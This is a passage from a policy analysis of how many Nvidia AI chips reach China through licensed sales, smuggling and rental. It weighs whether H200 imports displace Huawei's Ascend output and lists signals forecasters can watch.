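SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) sets out part of the firm's evidence. Power converts only roughly into computing. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling takes about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If the chips were all B300s, at around 2 kilowatts each, the same power would run 750,000, equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s. That higher figure is hard to accept when the estimate for the whole country is 4.4 million, unless the estimate of China's 10% share misses many smuggled chips.

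Those totals built up over several years. For 2026 alone, Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion using public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so when a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China counts an import from Taiwan that Taiwan never reported. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

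At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. Those chips equal 220,000 H100s if they are all of the H100's generation and 750,000 if they are all B300s. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which would lower the figure. SemiAnalysis thinks the largest flow is re-exports from the United States, which would raise it. The firm sells this kind of data and has argued for years that smuggling is larger than officials admit.

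*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's earlier analysis for Epoch AI, gives a much smaller estimate. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the same price per server, the gap equals about 64,000 chips. Either the trade grew several times over in 2026 or the two methods measure different things, and probably both are true.

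Nobody has published a count of rented chips that outsiders can check. The best indirect figure comes from *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. The American lead in 2027 is 7 to 1 if Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies, and 12 to 1 if it strictly controls rental, smuggling and H200 sales. If the American total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with 7/12 of the computing power they would have under the transactional approach. Rental, smuggling and licensed chips would therefore supply about two fifths of their computing power under the transactional approach.

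If we assume 500,000 smuggled chips in 2026 and leave out rental, C is 2.2 million, 1.8 million and 1.65 million in the table's three cases. Beijing's choice changes the year's total by a third at most. This slightly overstates the difference because R and a are linked. A company that can get H200s legally has less reason to pay triple for them on the unofficial market or to rent in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule restricting rental works in the opposite direction and gives Chinese firms more reason to import.

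### Would sales slow Huawei?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other technology figures argue, in Rhodium Group's summary, that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. In the formula, this means that s is well above zero. If so, H200 sales take orders from Huawei and blocking them returns those orders, so saying that sales slow Huawei is the same as saying that controls help it. Officials in Beijing seem to believe this too. They reportedly feared that a large supply of American processors would hold back Chinese chipmakers, which is why they don't want to buy.

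The other side holds that s is about zero. The Institute for Progress says that China will build up its own semiconductor industry regardless of US export policy. McGuire argues that any American chips would add capacity that Chinese firms badly need, because domestic production falls far short of demand. Some Chinese commentators agree. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's account of the debate inside China, describes a "buy" camp that argues Chinese AI will fall well behind without the most advanced chips.

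For 2026, the capacity limits favor the second view. In the table's middle case, Beijing admits 300,000 chips and s is 0.3, so the displaced output is 90,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 180,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei would not have made. That seems unlikely in a year when Huawei said it could not keep up with demand and buyers were paying three times the old price for H200 servers. If Alibaba had cancelled an order, another buyer would have taken the chips, and if Huawei had cut back, Cambricon and the other Chinese designers would have wanted the memory it no longer needed.

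The exception is the 950PR. Its memory is ordinary and easier to get, so its output depends more on demand. It also does inference work that an H200 does better. If imports displaced any chip in the short run, it would be this one, which makes up more than 40% of Huawei's estimated computing output. Beijing reportedly plans to steer H200s toward training and keep inference for Chinese processors, which would protect the 950PR whether or not officials intended that.

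Studies of American export controls find more research and more local buying after a denial, which gives some support to the claim that denial speeds up substitution. But while Washington's ban on finished accelerators brings Huawei customers, its bans on memory and chipmaking equipment keep Huawei from supplying them. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly a 5-nanometer process or worse until at least the end of the decade. As long as both sets of bans hold, blocking the sale of one more H200 mostly adds to Huawei's backlog of orders.

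The memory ban is a better example of denial helping a domestic producer. It removed the Korean suppliers from the Chinese market and left customers there with no alternative to CXMT. Reopening H200 sales leaves that protection in place because, as McGuire points out, American rules still forbid selling the H200's type of memory on its own.

This could look quite different in two years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese output grows, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from under 3 times to 9. Huawei would then have many more chips to sell, but they would compare worse with Nvidia's, so imports would take customers away from it. The value of s could therefore be 0 in 2026 and 0.3 in 2028, and the two camps probably disagree partly because they have different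 years in mind.

### Effects on later years' output

Imports could also hurt Huawei gradually by reducing the money or practice that goes into later chips. Suppose, as an extreme case, that admitting all 600,000 H200s in 2026 delayed Huawei's expansion by a year. In Epoch AI's figures, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and, in the optimistic scenario, around 15 million in 2030. Growth at a constant rate would give 3.9 million in 2029. With a year's delay, Huawei would make 1 million in 2029 and 3.9 million in 2030. China would lose about 14 million H100-equivalents over the two years in exchange for the 600,000 H200s.

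Computing power is getting more plentiful everywhere, so a chip gained in 2026 matters more to a country's relative position than one lost in 2029 or 2030. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, one H100-equivalent in 2026 would be as large a share of the year's new supply as 16 in 2029 or 39 in 2030. Scaled down that way, the loss of 14 million is worth about 470,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, somewhat less than the gain. A full year's delay would therefore roughly cancel the benefit for a country that cares about its position relative to rivals, but the loss would far outweigh the gain for one that wants to run as many AI services as possible in 2030.

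A delay that long is unlikely to come from lost orders alone. The pace depends mostly on CXMT, which will put only about 9% of its memory wafers into the high-bandwidth kind in 2026 and can pay for expansion from its ordinary business. Software is more exposed to lost orders. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the run still failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's analysts think Huawei's software could improve quickly if leading Chinese developers used it heavily and reported its faults, as American developers do for Nvidia. In another analysis, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. If H200s were plentiful, Huawei would therefore lose its most demanding testers. D wouldn't include this damage, because H100-equivalents measure peak speed regardless of how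 much of it the software can use.

Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a test of Huang's argument over several years. By 2030 the American lead under the transactional approach is 5 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly and 3 to 1 if it grows strongly. Under strict controls it is 17 to 1 with slow growth and 5 to 1 with strong growth. Suppose Huang is entirely right that controls turn slow growth into strong growth. Strict controls would then bring strong growth and the transactional approach slow growth, and the lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 either way. In 2027, however, it would be 12 to 1 under controls and 7 to 1 under the transactional approach. The case for sales therefore depends on something more, such as Chinese growth under controls that exceeds the strong scenario, or American firms putting the revenue to good use.

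### What published forecasts assumed about imports

Most forecasts from the winter of 2025–26 set a at 1, usually without discussing it. To illustrate the effect of the H200 decision, McGuire added exports of 3 million chips in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027 in full to Chinese production. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that what mattered was whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand chips or several million, and cited an estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year without restrictions. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that the new rule's 50% cap would allow about 890,000 chips. The Institute for Progress put the limit at up to a million.

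The last two estimates have held up well as upper limits. The Commerce Department approved about 879,000 chips by May, almost exactly the cap that IAPS had calculated. But Chinese firms seem to have received only 50,000 to 70,000, less than a tenth of the number approved and about a fiftieth of the number in McGuire's illustration. The forecasters argued about Washington's limit and hardly considered that Beijing might set a lower one. Their error on imports was far larger than any disagreement about Huawei's production.

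The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales. The second range also assumes that China buys everything it can. Tom's Hardware reports a more moderate forecast from the market researcher TrendForce, which expected domestic suppliers to win about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. If those suppliers made 1.1 million H100-equivalents, legal imports would have had to supply about as much again to fill the other half, but they supplied only around a twentieth of that amount.

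Scenario writers face the same problem over longer periods. *Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that China has 15% of the world's advanced computing power and puts about two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world total, into one national project. Epoch AI puts China's share at 10%. To get from 10% to 15% of a world total of 44 million H100-equivalents, China would need another 2.6 million, which is close to what forecasters thought it would buy in a year without restrictions. The scenario therefore gives China roughly the computing power it would have if both governments had allowed unrestricted trade. If China had 10% and put the same fraction into the national project, the project would have 6 or 7% of the world's computing power, within the range that the group gives for OpenAI.

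The American AI company Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In them, democracies hold a commanding lead if Washington tightens Chinese firms' access to computing power, and Chinese developers are close behind if Washington loosens it. Anthropic competes with those firms and favors tighter controls. Neither scenario covers what happened in 2026, when Washington loosened its rules and Beijing kept most of the chips out.

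### Putting probabilities on the outcomes

A forecaster can replace the single value of a with a probability for each outcome. The seven historical cases are a weak basis for these probabilities, but better than none. In five of them, the buyer had a real program of its own, and all five buyers were on a dual track two years after the reopening. Five cases are too few to rule out persistence. A standard remedy for small samples is to add one imaginary case to each outcome, which gives a probability of six in eight for the dual track and one in eight each for return and persistence.

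In 2026, Beijing admitted about a tenth of what was on offer. A forecaster might put the probability of seeing so little at 80% under a policy of persistence, 30% under a dual track that was slow to start, and 2% under a return. These three numbers are judgments, and other people will have their own. Multiplying each by its starting chance and rescaling the results to total 100% gives 31% for persistence, 69% for the dual track and 1% for a return (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding).

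With the import figures from the formula, the average is about 160,000 H100-equivalents a year (31% of 48,000, plus 69% of 210,000, plus a little for return). A forecaster who thinks a real dual track would have let in far more, and lowers the 30% to 10%, gets 56% for persistence and an average of about 120,000. This large change of opinion about Beijing lowers the average by only 40,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of domestic output.

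These estimates assume that the offer stands, but Nvidia stopped shipping in November. If there is a one-in-three chance that licensed sales resume in 2027, the average falls to about 55,000. If the chance is two in three, it is about 110,000. For now, Nvidia's next decision affects the forecast more than the exact balance between persistence and dual track. Nanos and colleagues report that Huang is back at Nvidia after a forced absence but expect no return to the old arrangements.

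The average of 160,000 chips can also be misleading because it combines separate outcomes, with a 31% chance that China persists, so it doesn't describe any one of them. The separate outcomes are more useful for judging whether a Chinese developer could gather 100,000 H200s for one large training run, since only some of them allow it.

| Signal | Term it affects | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales to China in Nvidia's quarterly results | M | Several quarters at zero would mean that the offer has lapsed |
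| A second round of import approvals from Beijing, or a published quota | a | Larger and regular quotas point to a dual track |
| Unsold Ascends, shorter waits or price cuts | s | The first good evidence that imports could displace domestic chips |
| Number of Ascend 960DTs shipped after the launch planned for early 2027 | D | Large numbers would mean that memory is less scarce than thought |
| Teardowns that identify the memory in new Ascends | D | Foreign memory would mean that stockpiles or smuggling still matter |
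| American licences for data centers that rent to Chinese firms, after the February 17, 2027 deadline | R | Few licences would cut rental and increase pressure for imports |
| Gaps between Chinese, Taiwanese and Malaysian trade figures | R | A narrower gap would suggest less smuggling, or better disguise |

The signals for D and s are best read together. If Ascend production grows and waiting times stay long, demand still exceeds supply, and imports would add to total computing power nearly one for one. If production grows and waits disappear, s has started to rise, and the same shipment of H200s adds less than it would have in 2026.

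Prices are harder to interpret. The price of an H200 server on China's unofficial market could fall because Beijing admitted more chips, smugglers found a better route, or buyers had become content with Ascends. These causes would change a, R and s respectively, but only the first two would raise the estimate of China's computing power from Nvidia chips.
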